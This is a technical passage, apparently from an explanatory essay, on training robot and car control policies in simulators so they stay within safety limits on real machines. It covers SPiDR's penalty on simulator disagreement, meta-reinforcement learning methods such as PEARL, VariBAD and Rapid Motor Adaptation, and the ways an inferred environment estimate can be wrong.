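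Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes fully for a tenth of a second in four simulators with different brakes:

| Deceleration (m/s²) | Next speed (m/s) | Distance covered (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.2 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 1.99 |

The mean speed is 19.5, so the variance of the speeds is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09)/4 = 0.05. The variance of the distances is only 0.000125, which makes v about 0.05. The training program adds this to the ordinary cost with a weight λ:

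c̃ = c + λv

With c = 0.1 and λ = 4, the penalised cost is 0.1 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.3. (As and colleagues use λ for a fixed weight that sets the degree of pessimism. It is not the Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training.)

If the car coasts instead, all four simulators give the same next state and the penalty is zero. If it brakes with a quarter of the force for four times as long, v at each step falls to a sixteenth and the total penalty falls to a quarter. The penalty thus favours early, gentle braking, which also suits a car whose brakes turn out to be weak. However, the penalty depends on the units of the state. Here, speed contributes 400 times as much to v as distance does because its numbers vary more.

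The method differs from ordinary domain randomisation only in the cost it records. One simulator advances the episode, n others are used to compute v, and any CMDP solver can train on the result. As and colleagues show v at eight moments in an example run of a four-legged robot. It is 0.2 or less at six of them, and 0.66 and 0.86 at the two where the robot becomes unstable.

With an ensemble size of n = 1, the variance is zero and SPiDR reduces to ordinary domain randomisation. As and colleagues tried ensemble sizes from 1 to 128 on three simulated walking and running tasks. From n = 8 upwards, the cost stayed within the limit on all three tasks, and the reward hardly changed. Up to n = 32, training took only slightly longer than with ordinary domain randomisation.

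### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem applies to the penalty with the true mismatch W, whereas the program uses λv. As and colleagues connect the two with a second result. With high probability,

max W ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where C₁ to C₄ do not depend on the particular state or action. The last two terms shrink as n grows. The term with ε does not. It measures how far the real dynamics may lie from the mixture of simulated ones, and a larger ensemble of the same simulators cannot reduce it. The weight λ has to be large enough to cover this term as well.

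As and colleagues assume that ε is small and call this a mild condition, because engineers choose μ from knowledge of the machine. The condition is stronger when the simulator leaves out part of the physics. If none of the simulators includes a sagging battery, their predictions of the next state can be nearly identical and all wrong. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount. Process and sensor noise would usually provide that spread, but the noise-free coasting car example above violates the assumption.

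The bound also requires the expected future cost to change gradually with the state. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses a threshold, like the one in the four-legged robot's trials, does not strictly meet this condition. At least one policy must also be able to satisfy the penalised limit. If none can, the engineers need a better simulator or a method that learns safely on the real machine.

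These conditions are hard to check for a physical robot, so much of the evidence comes from measured results. On six simulated tasks, As and colleagues compared the total penalty with the difference between training and test costs. The penalty was larger on all six, although the margin was close to zero on the humanoid walking task.

SPiDR also met the limit on all six, while ordinary domain randomisation and training in a single standard environment failed on all of them. Most of these tests changed properties that training had held fixed. For instance, the running four-legged robot trained with several motor strengths but only one ground friction, and the test lowered the friction. So v was useful even though the simulators used to compute it did not vary every property that the tests changed.

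### Trials on a race car and a four-legged robot

On hardware, the remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. It incurred a cost of 1 for every time step outside the arena, and a cost equal to its kinetic energy while in contact with an obstacle, so a hard crash counted for more than a light touch. The Unitree Go1 had to follow commands to walk forwards, walk sideways or turn, and incurred a cost of 1 for every time step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. Each method had policies from five random seeds, and each policy ran five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

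SPiDR met the limit on both machines, unlike ordinary domain randomisation. In the real-world tests, domain randomisation's cost was 6.2 times SPiDR's on the car and 26.1 times on the Go1. These ratios don't show how far either method was from the limit d, which the charts show only as a line marked "Budget". When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm, the outcome was the same.

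The extra caution did not reduce reward much in these tasks. On the car, SPiDR's policies achieved more reward than those trained with ordinary domain randomisation, which drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, reward fell by a similar amount for both methods between simulation and reality.

RAMU's policies followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. This is weak evidence against risk measures themselves, because RAMU trained in one standard environment, without randomisation and with its default settings. As and colleagues think the lack of randomisation was the main reason for the falls, but they did not test RAMU with randomisation. In simulation, RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well on most tasks, but SPiDR did much better on the race car.

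A simpler remedy would be to train with a limit below the real one and keep the difference as a margin. As and colleagues tried this on the real car with training limits of 7.5 and 0. The cost fell but stayed above the real limit. At a training limit of 0, the solver did not find a policy that met even the simulated limit. A lower limit also applies the same margin in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate, while v adds caution mainly where the simulators disagree.

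Someone still has to choose SPiDR's penalty weight, λ. As and colleagues first measure the typical size of v in simulation and pick a range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start on the real machine with the largest weight and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe if the first weight is large enough, but the balance between safety and reward depends partly on real trials. For the car, they tested weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 met the limit while performing well.

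### What fixed caution gives up

Any penalty on the cost rules out some policies that would have been safe on the real machine. As and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may avoid high-reward states that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, and their theorem does not limit how much reward is lost. Han and Feng similarly argue that robust training and domain randomisation in general reduce performance or leave some risk when the real dynamics differ from the modelled ones.

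A pessimistic policy can lose a lot of reward when the real machine is better than the worst case. Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 35 metres. With the weakest brakes in the platoon's test range, which slow it at 3.6 m/s², it can drive at no more than 16 m/s. With the strongest, which slow it at 9 m/s², it could drive at 25 m/s. A policy that has to be safe with any brakes in the range drives at 16 m/s even with the strongest. The speed part of the platoon's reward rises with the square of speed, so with the strongest brakes the policy loses 60% of the speed reward it could have earned.

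Lowering λ after a few real trials recovers some of this reward, but it makes the policy less cautious everywhere. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a cautious policy from a simulator as a safe starting point. Its method, SOOPER, learns a model of the real machine from experience, tries actions that might earn more reward, and falls back on the cautious policy when the model's uncertainty makes those actions too risky. The paper proves that SOOPER is safe throughout learning, and its tests include real hardware, but the policy has to keep training on the real machine.

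The policies in SPiDR's theory choose each action using only the current state. As and colleagues note that, under domain randomisation, the best policy may also need to use the history. A policy without that history would still drive at 16 metres per second after an hour of strong braking, because its input does not record how quickly the car slowed down before.

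## How a policy infers its environment from recent experience

Suppose two automated cars drive in identical platoons, at the same speed and distance from the car ahead, but one has strong brakes and the other has weak ones. The nine numbers in the platoon's state do not include brake strength, so a policy that reads only the state sends both cars the same command. The car with weak brakes has to brake hard immediately to avoid closing in on the car ahead. The same command would slow the car with strong brakes so sharply that the car behind would come too close. To treat the two cars differently, the policy needs an extra input, such as a record of how each car responded to earlier commands.

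### What a blind policy must lose

In the platoon example, the same state requires different actions in different environments, a problem called *task aliasing*. Han and Feng prove that when this happens, a blind policy, whose input contains no information about the environment, loses reward in at least one of the environments.

Let Q₁(a) and Q₂(a) be the expected returns after action a in the shared state, in environments 1 and 2. Each environment has its own best action, and the wrong one loses at least δ:

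Q₁(a₁) − Q₁(a₂) ≥ δ and Q₂(a₂) − Q₂(a₁) ≥ δ

A blind policy chooses a₁ with the same probability p in both environments because its input is the same. In environment 1 it makes the wrong choice with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is at least (1 − p)δ. In environment 2 its expected loss is at least pδ. These two bounds add up to δ, so the larger is at least δ/2.

If δ is 10, a policy with p = 0.5 loses 5 in each environment, and one with p = 0.8 loses 2 in the first and 8 in the second. A deterministic policy loses 10 in one of them. More training data cannot remove the loss, because no value of p makes it zero in both environments.

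The proof covers a single decision between two actions. If moderate braking were also an option and lost only 1 in each environment, a blind policy that always braked moderately would do better than δ/2. Pessimistic training is designed to find such compromises, such as never driving faster than is safe with the weakest brakes. But sometimes no compromise is safe. Han and Feng note that a blind policy cannot avoid unsafe actions in every environment if the actions that satisfy the cost limit differ between environments.

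A short record of driving can be enough to tell the two cars apart. In one 50-millisecond step of full braking, a car that decelerates at 9 m/s² slows by 0.45 m/s, while one that decelerates at 3.6 m/s² slows by 0.18 m/s. But a transition recorded while cruising contains almost no information about the brakes.

### Adapting through weights or memory

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy on many environments so that it adapts quickly to a new one. The methods differ mainly in what changes during adaptation, which can be the network's weights, the memory of a recurrent network, or a latent context.

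The best-known method that changes the weights is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It looks for starting weights θ from which one or a few training updates produce a good policy. For each training environment i, with a loss Lᵢ equal to the negative return, it makes a trial update:

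θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

It then changes the starting weights to reduce the losses *after* those updates:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

For example, a policy might have a single weight θ, the distance from an obstacle at which the car starts to brake. Meta-training has set θ to 40 metres, but the car now has weak brakes and the policy's loss is (θ − 60)². The gradient at 40 is −40, so an update with α = 0.25 moves the braking distance to 50 metres, and a second update moves it to 55.

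Collecting data for the first gradient update can be dangerous, because the car has to drive with the 40-metre setting and may crash. Finn and colleagues point out that each further update needs new runs with the updated policy. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add that a deployed machine may be unable to compute gradients at all, and that updates can erase behaviour the policy learned earlier. Their baselines include MAML with a penalty on cost and a newer gradient method designed to stay safe during adaptation.

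*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) keeps the weights fixed after training and lets a recurrent network's memory change instead. At every step, the network receives the new state, the last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It uses them to update its *hidden state*, a list of internal numbers that influences the next action. The hidden state carries over between episodes in the same environment and resets when the environment changes. Training maximises the total reward across all episodes in an environment, so exploring early can lead to more reward in later episodes. In a maze, the best strategy is to search for the target in the first episode and go straight to it in the next.

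How well RL² compared with hand-designed algorithms depended on how long the network had to remember. On small, randomly generated decision problems with ten episodes each, RL² earned a reward of 156, compared with 150 for the best hand-designed algorithm. With 100 episodes, it earned 1,914, compared with 1,974 for the best hand-designed algorithm. On another long task where RL² fell behind, the same network caught up when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate the better algorithm. This suggests that the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning used to train the network, not from the network's memory.

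*In-context reinforcement learning* is the recent form of this idea. It replaces the older recurrent network with a transformer or a state-space model, both of which handle long sequences well. The network reads a growing history while its weights stay fixed. Moeini and colleagues describe two ways to train it. Supervised pretraining teaches the network to imitate other algorithms from recordings of them learning, and reinforcement pretraining trains it directly to earn high returns across many environments. Research on robots is active, and the survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) cites more than 360 works.

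Moeini and colleagues also add a cost limit, d. Their method, SCARED, requires the expected cost to stay within this limit in every episode, including early ones, when the policy is still inferring its environment. If the limit is 10 and three episodes have expected costs of 14, 8 and 5, SCARED penalises the excess of 4 in the first episode. The lower costs of the other two do not offset it, even though the average is 9. The policy also receives the remaining cost budget as an input, so an operator can make it more or less cautious without retraining. In simulated navigation and running tasks, SCARED earned more reward at lower cost than the baselines, and its cost fell as the history grew.

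### From transitions to a latent context

A recurrent network's hidden state mixes information about the environment with everything else the network stores. Latent-context methods separate the two by using a context encoder to infer the latent context z, which an otherwise ordinary policy takes as an additional input.

The encoder that Han and Feng use for the platoon follows a design called PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL), from *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* by Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019). *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes PEARL as a landmark algorithm and a frequently used benchmark.

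Each platoon transition consists of 21 numbers: nine for the state, one for the action, nine for the next state, one for the reward and one for the cost. For each transition, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of the five components of z. These define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, Ψ(z | transition n), which represents what that transition alone indicates about the environment. The encoder then multiplies the distributions from all N transitions:

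q(z | D) ∝ Ψ(z | transition 1) × … × Ψ(z | transition N)

Here D is the set of transitions, and q is the *belief*, the probability distribution over z given the data. A product of Gaussians is again a Gaussian. For one component of z, with means μₙ and variances σₙ², its variance σ² and mean μ are

1/σ² = Σ 1/σₙ² and μ = σ² Σ μₙ/σₙ²

The quantity 1/σ² is the *precision*. Precisions add up, and each transition influences the mean in proportion to its precision.

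For example, one component of z might depend on the brakes. A hard-braking transition contains much more information about them than a cruising transition, so its variance might be 0.25 rather than 4.

| Transitions | Precision | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cruising | 0.25 | 4 |
| 10 cruising | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 hard braking | 4 | 0.25 |
| 10 cruising and 1 hard braking | 6.5 | 0.15 |

The single braking transition narrows the belief more than all ten cruising transitions together, and as much as 16 cruising transitions would. It also has more weight in the mean. If the cruising transitions all have a mean of 0 and the braking transition has a mean of 1.3, the combined mean is (2.5 × 0 + 4 × 1.3)/6.5 = 0.8.

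The product does not depend on the order of the transitions. Rakelly and colleagues argue that order is irrelevant if the state contains everything that affects the next step, because each transition is then a complete observation of how the environment responds. When they replaced the product with a recurrent network, training was slower but final performance was similar. The argument is weaker for a machine whose motors respond late, because a command's effect then appears in a later transition than the command.

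Multiplying the distributions also treats every transition as independent evidence. A hundred nearly identical cruising transitions would reduce the variance from 4 to 0.04, even though they provide hardly more information about the brakes than one does.

Before the first transition, the product has no factors, so the policy uses a *prior*, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for each component. PEARL does not include this prior in the product, so a single cruising transition could give a variance of 4, which is larger than the prior's. If the prior were included, the variance would be 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and new data could only narrow the belief.

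For the platoon, Han and Feng compute the belief from 128 transitions, or 6.4 seconds of driving. This takes about 0.08 milliseconds on a desktop computer, a tiny part of the 50-millisecond control step. The policy then chooses an action based on 14 numbers, nine from the state and five from z. The reward and cost critics also receive z, so their values for the same action can differ between environments.

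### Training the encoder

The encoder has no table of correct values for z. It learns from the errors of the critics, together with a penalty that limits how much information z carries. Han and Feng minimise

β_r L_r + β_c L_c + β_KL KL( q(z | D) ‖ p(z) )

where L_r and L_c are the losses of the reward and cost critics, p(z) is the prior, and the three β are fixed weights. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

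In PEARL, a critic's loss is the squared difference between its prediction for the present step and a target made up of the reward just received and the critic's estimate for the next state. (Han and Feng's critics predict a whole distribution, so their loss has a different formula, but it has the same effect on the encoder.) Suppose hard braking in some state leads to a future cost of 10 with strong brakes and 30 with weak ones. If z is the same for both cars, the best prediction is 20, which gives a squared error of 100 for each. If z differs, the critic can predict both costs correctly. Training therefore changes the encoder so that environments with different future costs or rewards get different values of z.

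The critic loss also controls the variances. During training, the program draws z at random from the belief:

z = μ + σε

where ε is a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If σ is large, the values drawn for strong and weak brakes overlap and the critic's errors rise. The loss therefore favours small variances for transitions that help to predict future rewards and costs, which is how a hard-braking transition comes to count for more than a cruising one.

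The KL penalty pulls in the opposite direction. For one component of z with mean μ and variance σ² it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero if the belief equals the prior, and about 0.83 for the belief in the table's last row (mean 0.8, variance 0.15). With β_KL = 0.1, that component adds 0.083 to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the weighted critic losses by more than 0.083.

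Without the penalty, the encoder could use z to identify individual training environments by irrelevant details, such as the lead car's speed trace. Rakelly and colleagues describe the penalty as a bottleneck that lets through only what the policy needs to adapt, which reduces overfitting. The penalty also keeps beliefs close to the prior, so a value of z drawn before any real data resembles values the policy was trained on. In Han and Feng's simulated navigation task, the KL divergence fell at first and then levelled off above zero, so the encoder was still using z, but its beliefs were not moving further from the prior.

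The encoder and critics depend on each other because the critics use z to make predictions and the encoder learns from the critics' errors. Han and Feng alternate between them, updating one while the other is frozen. They prove that this alternation does not diverge and that the parameters settle near a point where further updates change little. The proof assumes the loss is smooth and the gradient estimates are unbiased. It does not show that the resulting z distinguishes every pair of environments whose differences matter for safety.

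PEARL's policy and critics can learn from old transitions, including those that earlier versions of the policy produced, which is one reason PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer simulated steps than previous methods. The encoder must be trained on recent transitions, because on a new machine it will receive transitions from the finished policy. When Rakelly and colleagues let the encoder draw from the entire stored history in a test on a simulated running robot, performance dropped significantly.

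They also found that training the encoder through the critic worked better than training it to predict states and rewards, or to maximise the policy's return directly. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, later compared three training signals for a similar encoder: the true simulator parameters, the error in predicting the next state, and the policy's own loss. They tested the resulting policies on a standard simulated control task and on a physical Franka Panda robot arm that pushed a box to a target. The policies with a context outperformed the blind policy in all settings, but the best training signal depended on the task. These experiments had no cost limit, so they did not test whether inferring the environment from experience also helps a robot stay within a safety limit.

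### Acting on a belief that changes at every step

PEARL adapts between episodes. At the start of an episode, it draws one value of z from the belief, acts on that value until the episode ends, and then updates the belief with the new data. This method, called *posterior sampling*, makes exploration consistent because the policy follows one hypothesis long enough to test it. A version of PEARL that used a single estimate instead of a distribution failed on a navigation task that rewarded the robot only near a hidden goal.

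For a car, one hypothesis may be that the brakes are strong. If the policy happens to draw that value of z, it drives as if the brakes were strong for the whole episode, even if they are weak. Once the first real transitions arrive, Han and Feng avoid this by giving the policy the mean of the belief, which they update while the car drives. However, the mean doesn't show how uncertain the belief is. If the mean is 0, the policy acts identically whether the variance is 1 or 0.01, so any extra caution has to come from another part of the system.

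VariBAD, by Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), gives the policy the entire belief. Its encoder, a recurrent network, reads each new transition and outputs an updated mean and variance for every component of z. The policy receives these numbers along with the state, so it can learn to drive slowly while the variance is high and faster once it has fallen, even if the mean has not changed.

Training differs from PEARL's as well. VariBAD adds a *decoder*, a network that predicts states and rewards from z, and at each step t it maximises

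E[ log p(all states and rewards | z) ] − KL( q(z | hₜ) ‖ q(z | hₜ₋₁) )

where hₜ is the history up to step t, and E averages over values of z drawn from the current belief. The first term is high if the decoder can use z to predict the whole run, including the part after step t. The program can compute this because the full run is on record during training. To predict a future braking manoeuvre, z must contain information about the brakes before the manoeuvre takes place. The KL term compares each belief with the one from the previous step, whereas PEARL always compares it with the same fixed prior. Frequent large changes are therefore penalised, but a belief can move a long way from its starting point if the evidence accumulates. After training, VariBAD no longer uses the decoder.

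Because the belief is part of the policy's input, the policy can also learn when information is worth collecting. A *Bayes-optimal* policy has the highest expected return given its uncertainty about the environment. It explores only if the expected benefit exceeds the loss of reward. A car with such a policy might tap its brakes while the gap ahead is still large, which slows the car slightly but reveals the brake strength before an emergency. Computing a Bayes-optimal policy exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest problems, and VariBAD approximates one without a formal guarantee.

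Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that looks for a hidden goal on a grid of 25 cells. As the robot moves, the predicted chance of a reward falls to zero in the cells it has visited, and it searches the remaining ones systematically. A robot using posterior sampling picks a possible goal, goes there, picks another, and often crosses the same cells again. On four simulated locomotion tasks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to do well in the third. This delay matters because a real machine has to stay within its safety limit in the first two episodes too. The delay occurs because PEARL holds z fixed for an episode. Han and Feng's version avoids it by updating z during the drive.

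### Learning from a policy that has the true parameters

A simulator contains the exact values of mass, friction and motor strength, but neither PEARL nor VariBAD uses them. Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses them to train a *teacher* policy for a four-legged robot. A second network, the *student*, then learns to produce the same z without those values.

The teacher's environment data consists of 17 numbers: the mass and its position on the robot, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the ground friction and the local terrain height. An encoder compresses them into a vector z of eight numbers, which the policy receives together with the robot's state and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together over 1.2 billion simulated steps, which takes about a day on one desktop machine. Through this joint training, z comes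 to contain the information from the 17 numbers that is useful to the policy.

On the real robot those 17 numbers are unavailable, so the student estimates z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator can compute the teacher's z for every such history. This turns the student's training into ordinary supervised learning, with the loss

‖ẑ − z‖²

where ẑ is the student's estimate. The data comes from runs in which the policy acts on the student's own estimates, including the poor ones at the start of training. If it came only from runs with the correct z, the student would learn from smooth walking alone and would have no examples of the stumbles that follow a wrong estimate.

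Kumar and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives in simulation. The physical parameters in the test came from slightly wider ranges than in training and changed at random during each run.

| Policy | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Teacher, with the true parameters | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation, without z | 62.4% |
| Explicit estimate of the 17 parameters | 56.5% |
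| Rapid Motor Adaptation with the student switched off | 52.1% |

The student recovered most of the advantage of having the true parameters. The same policy then ran on a Unitree A1 robot without further training. With its feet wrapped in plastic to make them more slippery, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one recorded run, two components of ẑ changed when the feet began to slip. They kept their new values while the ground remained slippery, even after the robot regained its rhythm.

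These hardware tests measured whether the robot finished its course, with only five trials per indoor condition and no cost limit. They also show that adaptation can improve performance even when there are few accidents to prevent. When Kumar and colleagues switched off the student and loaded the robot with more than 8 kilograms, it rarely fell but failed to move forward. With the student on, it carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate.

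In two-stage training, engineers have to choose a finished teacher before the student can start, and if they later improve the teacher, they must train the student again. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, train both at once, so the student has to follow a z that keeps changing as the teacher learns. They tested their method, SPARC, in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, which has about 500 car models. They trained policies on the 80% of cars with the most typical properties and tested them on the remaining 20%. The table gives the share of these unseen cars that completed a lap on each of three tracks.

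| Input during the test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Observation and history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Observation and true car properties | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

On all three tracks, SPARC did at least as well as the other methods that lacked access to the true properties. However, most of the margins are small, and each figure averages only three training runs. On the Nürburgring, Rapid Motor Adaptation completed fewer laps than a policy with no history, so adding an inferred context does not guarantee an improvement.

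### What z stands for

The training of these encoders does not require one component of z to represent brake strength and another tyre friction. Kumar and colleagues state that z does not have to be correct in any "ground truth" sense, as long as it leads to the right action.

The data often can't determine the physical parameters anyway. A 1,000-kilogram car with a braking force of 9,000 newtons slows at 9 m/s², and so does an 800-kilogram car with a braking force of 7,200 newtons. From a record of braking, we can calculate the ratio of force to mass but neither quantity on its own. A policy that decides when to brake needs only this ratio, so z doesn't have to represent anything else.

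This may explain why, in the four-legged robot's tests, explicitly estimating all 17 parameters did worse than even the policy without context. But estimating physical parameters helped in the experiments by Iannotta and colleagues, where encoders that learned from the true parameters also outperformed the blind policy. There the parameters stayed fixed throughout each episode, while the four-legged robot's could change at any moment.

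Even a policy that is given the exact physical parameters can perform poorly outside its training range. In the tests by Grooten and colleagues, the policy with the true car properties completed all or nearly all of its laps with cars from its training set, but with unusual cars it ranked last on two of the three tracks. It received accurate properties for the unusual cars but had never learned to drive cars with such values.

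The numbers in z also have no fixed units or signs. If training had reversed the sign of one component, the policy and the critics would have adapted to the reversed sign, and the car would drive the same. Two training runs can therefore assign different values of z to the same car. An engineer cannot check an estimate such as z₁ = 0.8 against a measurement of the brakes, only against the z that the same encoder produces from a much longer record of the same car.

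## When the inferred environment is wrong

The policy acts on z even when z is wrong. If the encoder infers strong brakes in a car whose brakes are weak, the car may drive faster than it would without an encoder. Five problems can cause such errors, and each would look different in tests.

| Problem | Example | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Too few transitions | The car has just set off | Violations cluster at the start of a run |
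| Uninformative transitions | The car has only braked gently | z is the same on dry and slippery roads until the first hard braking |
| Environment outside the training range | The brakes are weaker than any in training | Violations continue however long the record gets |
| Changing environment | Rain starts during the drive | Violations follow the change and stop once old transitions drop out of the record |
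| Encoder that recognises behaviour | The encoder takes fast driving as a sign of strong brakes | z changes when a different policy drives the same car |

### A belief that can only narrow

Because the precisions of the encoder's Gaussian factors add, each new transition lowers the belief's variance, whatever the mean of its factor. Contradictory evidence therefore narrows the belief as much as consistent evidence does. Suppose two hard-braking transitions produce factors with a variance of 0.25 each, one with a mean of 1.3 (strong brakes) and the other with a mean of −1.3 (weak brakes). The combined belief has a variance of 0.125 and a mean of 0, which represents medium brakes and matches neither transition. The variance would be the same if both means were 1.3.

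An engineer could look for such contradictions by adding up (μₙ − μ)²/σₙ² over the transitions. For N independent measurements with correct variances, the sum averages N − 1. Here the sum should be about 1, but it is 13.5. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026) argues that a single Gaussian is too simple when the evidence supports several distinct possibilities, and replaces it with a distribution that can have several peaks.

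An error that is the same in every transition does not make the transitions contradict each other. If a faulty sensor shifts each transition's mean by 0.5, and each transition has a variance of 4, the belief after 128 transitions has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The correct value is then nearly three standard deviations from the belief's mean, and more driving narrows the belief further around the wrong value.

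Abouagour and Min (2026), in *Audit Before You Commit*, measured this effect on a robot that taps a surface to locate a hole and then has one attempt to insert a peg. The robot's belief consists of 1,024 weighted guesses about the hole. After each tap, the robot multiplies each guess's weight by how well that guess fits the reading, much as the encoder multiplies its factors. In simulation, five well-chosen taps cut the average failure rate from 82% to 23%.

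As random taps accumulated, the robot's belief about the position became narrower but more often wrong. In up to 16.9% of episodes, the true position lay outside the range of the robot's guesses, and its predicted failure rate was up to 31 percentage points too low. The cause was a 2.1-millimetre error in the robot's model of when the probe would drop into the hole. The model had passed an earlier check against the simulator because none of the tap positions checked fell in the band where it was wrong. Correcting this one number cut failures from 35.4% to 11.2% in new simulated cases.

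Abouagour and Min also tried conformal calibration, which uses cases with known answers to adjust the range of positions until it contains the true one with a chosen probability, here 80%. This restored coverage, but the robot still went ahead when its estimate was confident and wrong. On a physical arm, replaying recorded taps with a deliberately wrong model produced the same warning signs. The experiments did not use a neural encoder, so they show the mechanism but not how often it would affect a car like the one in the platoon.

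The theory of context encoders largely rules out this problem by assumption. Han and Feng assume that the encoder's mean approaches a stable value z* as real transitions accumulate, and define the error in the inferred context as the distance from z*. But z* itself can lead to the wrong action. They estimate the size of the error in simulation, and this estimate bounds the real error only with a stated probability. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly assumes that the inferred context z predicts rewards and dynamics nearly as well as the task's true identity would, and adds a term to its error bound for the remaining difference.

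### Too little evidence, or the wrong kind

At the start of a drive there are no transitions, so the policy acts on a value of z from the prior. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, compare this stage to a car's factory settings, which have to be safe in every country where the car is sold. PEARL's training objective considers only the return after inference, so they add the return before it:

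E[return with z from the belief] + α E[return with z from the prior]

The new method, PEARL⁺, keeps PEARL's KL penalty. In three simulated tasks (two with walking robots and one with a car merging onto a highway), PEARL⁺ was significantly safer than PEARL before adaptation. A larger α gives more weight to the period before adaptation but lowers performance afterward.

More transitions help only if they contain the missing information. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026), whose encoder learns from safety as well as reward, treats adaptation as complete once the agent has collected sufficient context. How much context is sufficient depends on what the agent does while collecting it. Tyres can slow a car at up to 7.8 m/s² on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and at up to 2.9 m/s² on a road with a coefficient of 0.3. In this simple model, a car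 that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² slows identically on both roads, so even an hour of such driving cannot reveal the friction. In an emergency, however, the car would need more than twice as far to stop on the slippery road.

In such cases friction is not *identifiable*, meaning that different values produce the same data. A correct belief about friction would stay as wide as the prior, but the product of Gaussians still narrows if each gentle transition adds some precision.

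The encoder can also be at fault. *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (2022) describes *posterior collapse* in PEARL, where a component of z stops carrying information during training. Computing the KL divergence between belief and prior separately for each component exposes this, because a collapsed component's divergence stays near zero in every environment. If a car's encoder had lost the component for friction, braking hard would not help the car infer how slippery the road is.

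Some missing information is harmless. In slow traffic, a driving policy does not need an accurate estimate of friction, because the car can stop in time whether or not the road is slippery. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026), which deals with hidden changes in a robot's dynamics, therefore separates uncertainty that affects the return a task can achieve from uncertainty about mechanisms the task does not use.

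### Environments outside the training range

An encoder produces a z for any transitions, even those of a car unlike any in its training. Besides the unseen cars, Grooten and colleagues tested SPARC, which trains teacher and student together, in several other environments unlike those in training. In one experiment, they varied a racing car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of the normal values during training, then tested the policies at 50% to 150%. In another, simulated robots ran in winds drawn from a range twice as wide as in training. The table shows average results outside the training range, from three training runs per method for the car and five for the robots.

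| Input during the test | Car: laps completed | Cheetah: return | Hopper: return | Walker: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 98.8% | 5,725 | 1,274 | 2,496 |
| Observation and history | 98.3% | 8,760 | 1,367 | 1,535 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 99.2% | 9,034 | 1,308 | 2,306 |
| SPARC | 99.9% | 10,018 | 1,348 | 2,528 |
| Observation and true properties | 99.3% | 7,821 | 1,710 | 2,325 |

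History helped the cheetah robot a lot, but on the walker the policy with plain history did much worse than the one without any. SPARC avoided that loss, although its lead over the history-free policy on the walker is well within the variation between training runs. With the car, Rapid Motor Adaptation performed worst when a light body was combined with a powerful engine.

After an update changed the racing game's physics, the researchers ran policies trained on the old version in the new one. SPARC failed to complete a lap in fewer than 5% of the unseen cars, while the policy that received the true car properties failed in about 10%. Those properties described the cars but not the changed physics, whereas a driving history reflects both. All these tests were in simulation and had no cost limit, so an unfinished lap is the closest they come to a safety violation.

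Rare combinations of parameters can cause violations even when each value is inside the training range. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, trained a controller to swing up a pole on a cart while the pole's length and both masses varied. Most violations occurred when all three values were extreme. If parameters vary independently and uniformly, the chance that all three fall in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges is 0.2³, or 0.8%. For the platoon's six parameters, the chance is about one in 16,000, so the 2,048 training environments probably include no such car.

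Dangerous transitions are rare in training data too. Chen and colleagues' method, CASRL, includes more of them when training the model that predicts the next state. In a second simulated task, in which a robot arm feeds a patient, this made predictions more accurate in unsafe states without making them worse in safe ones.

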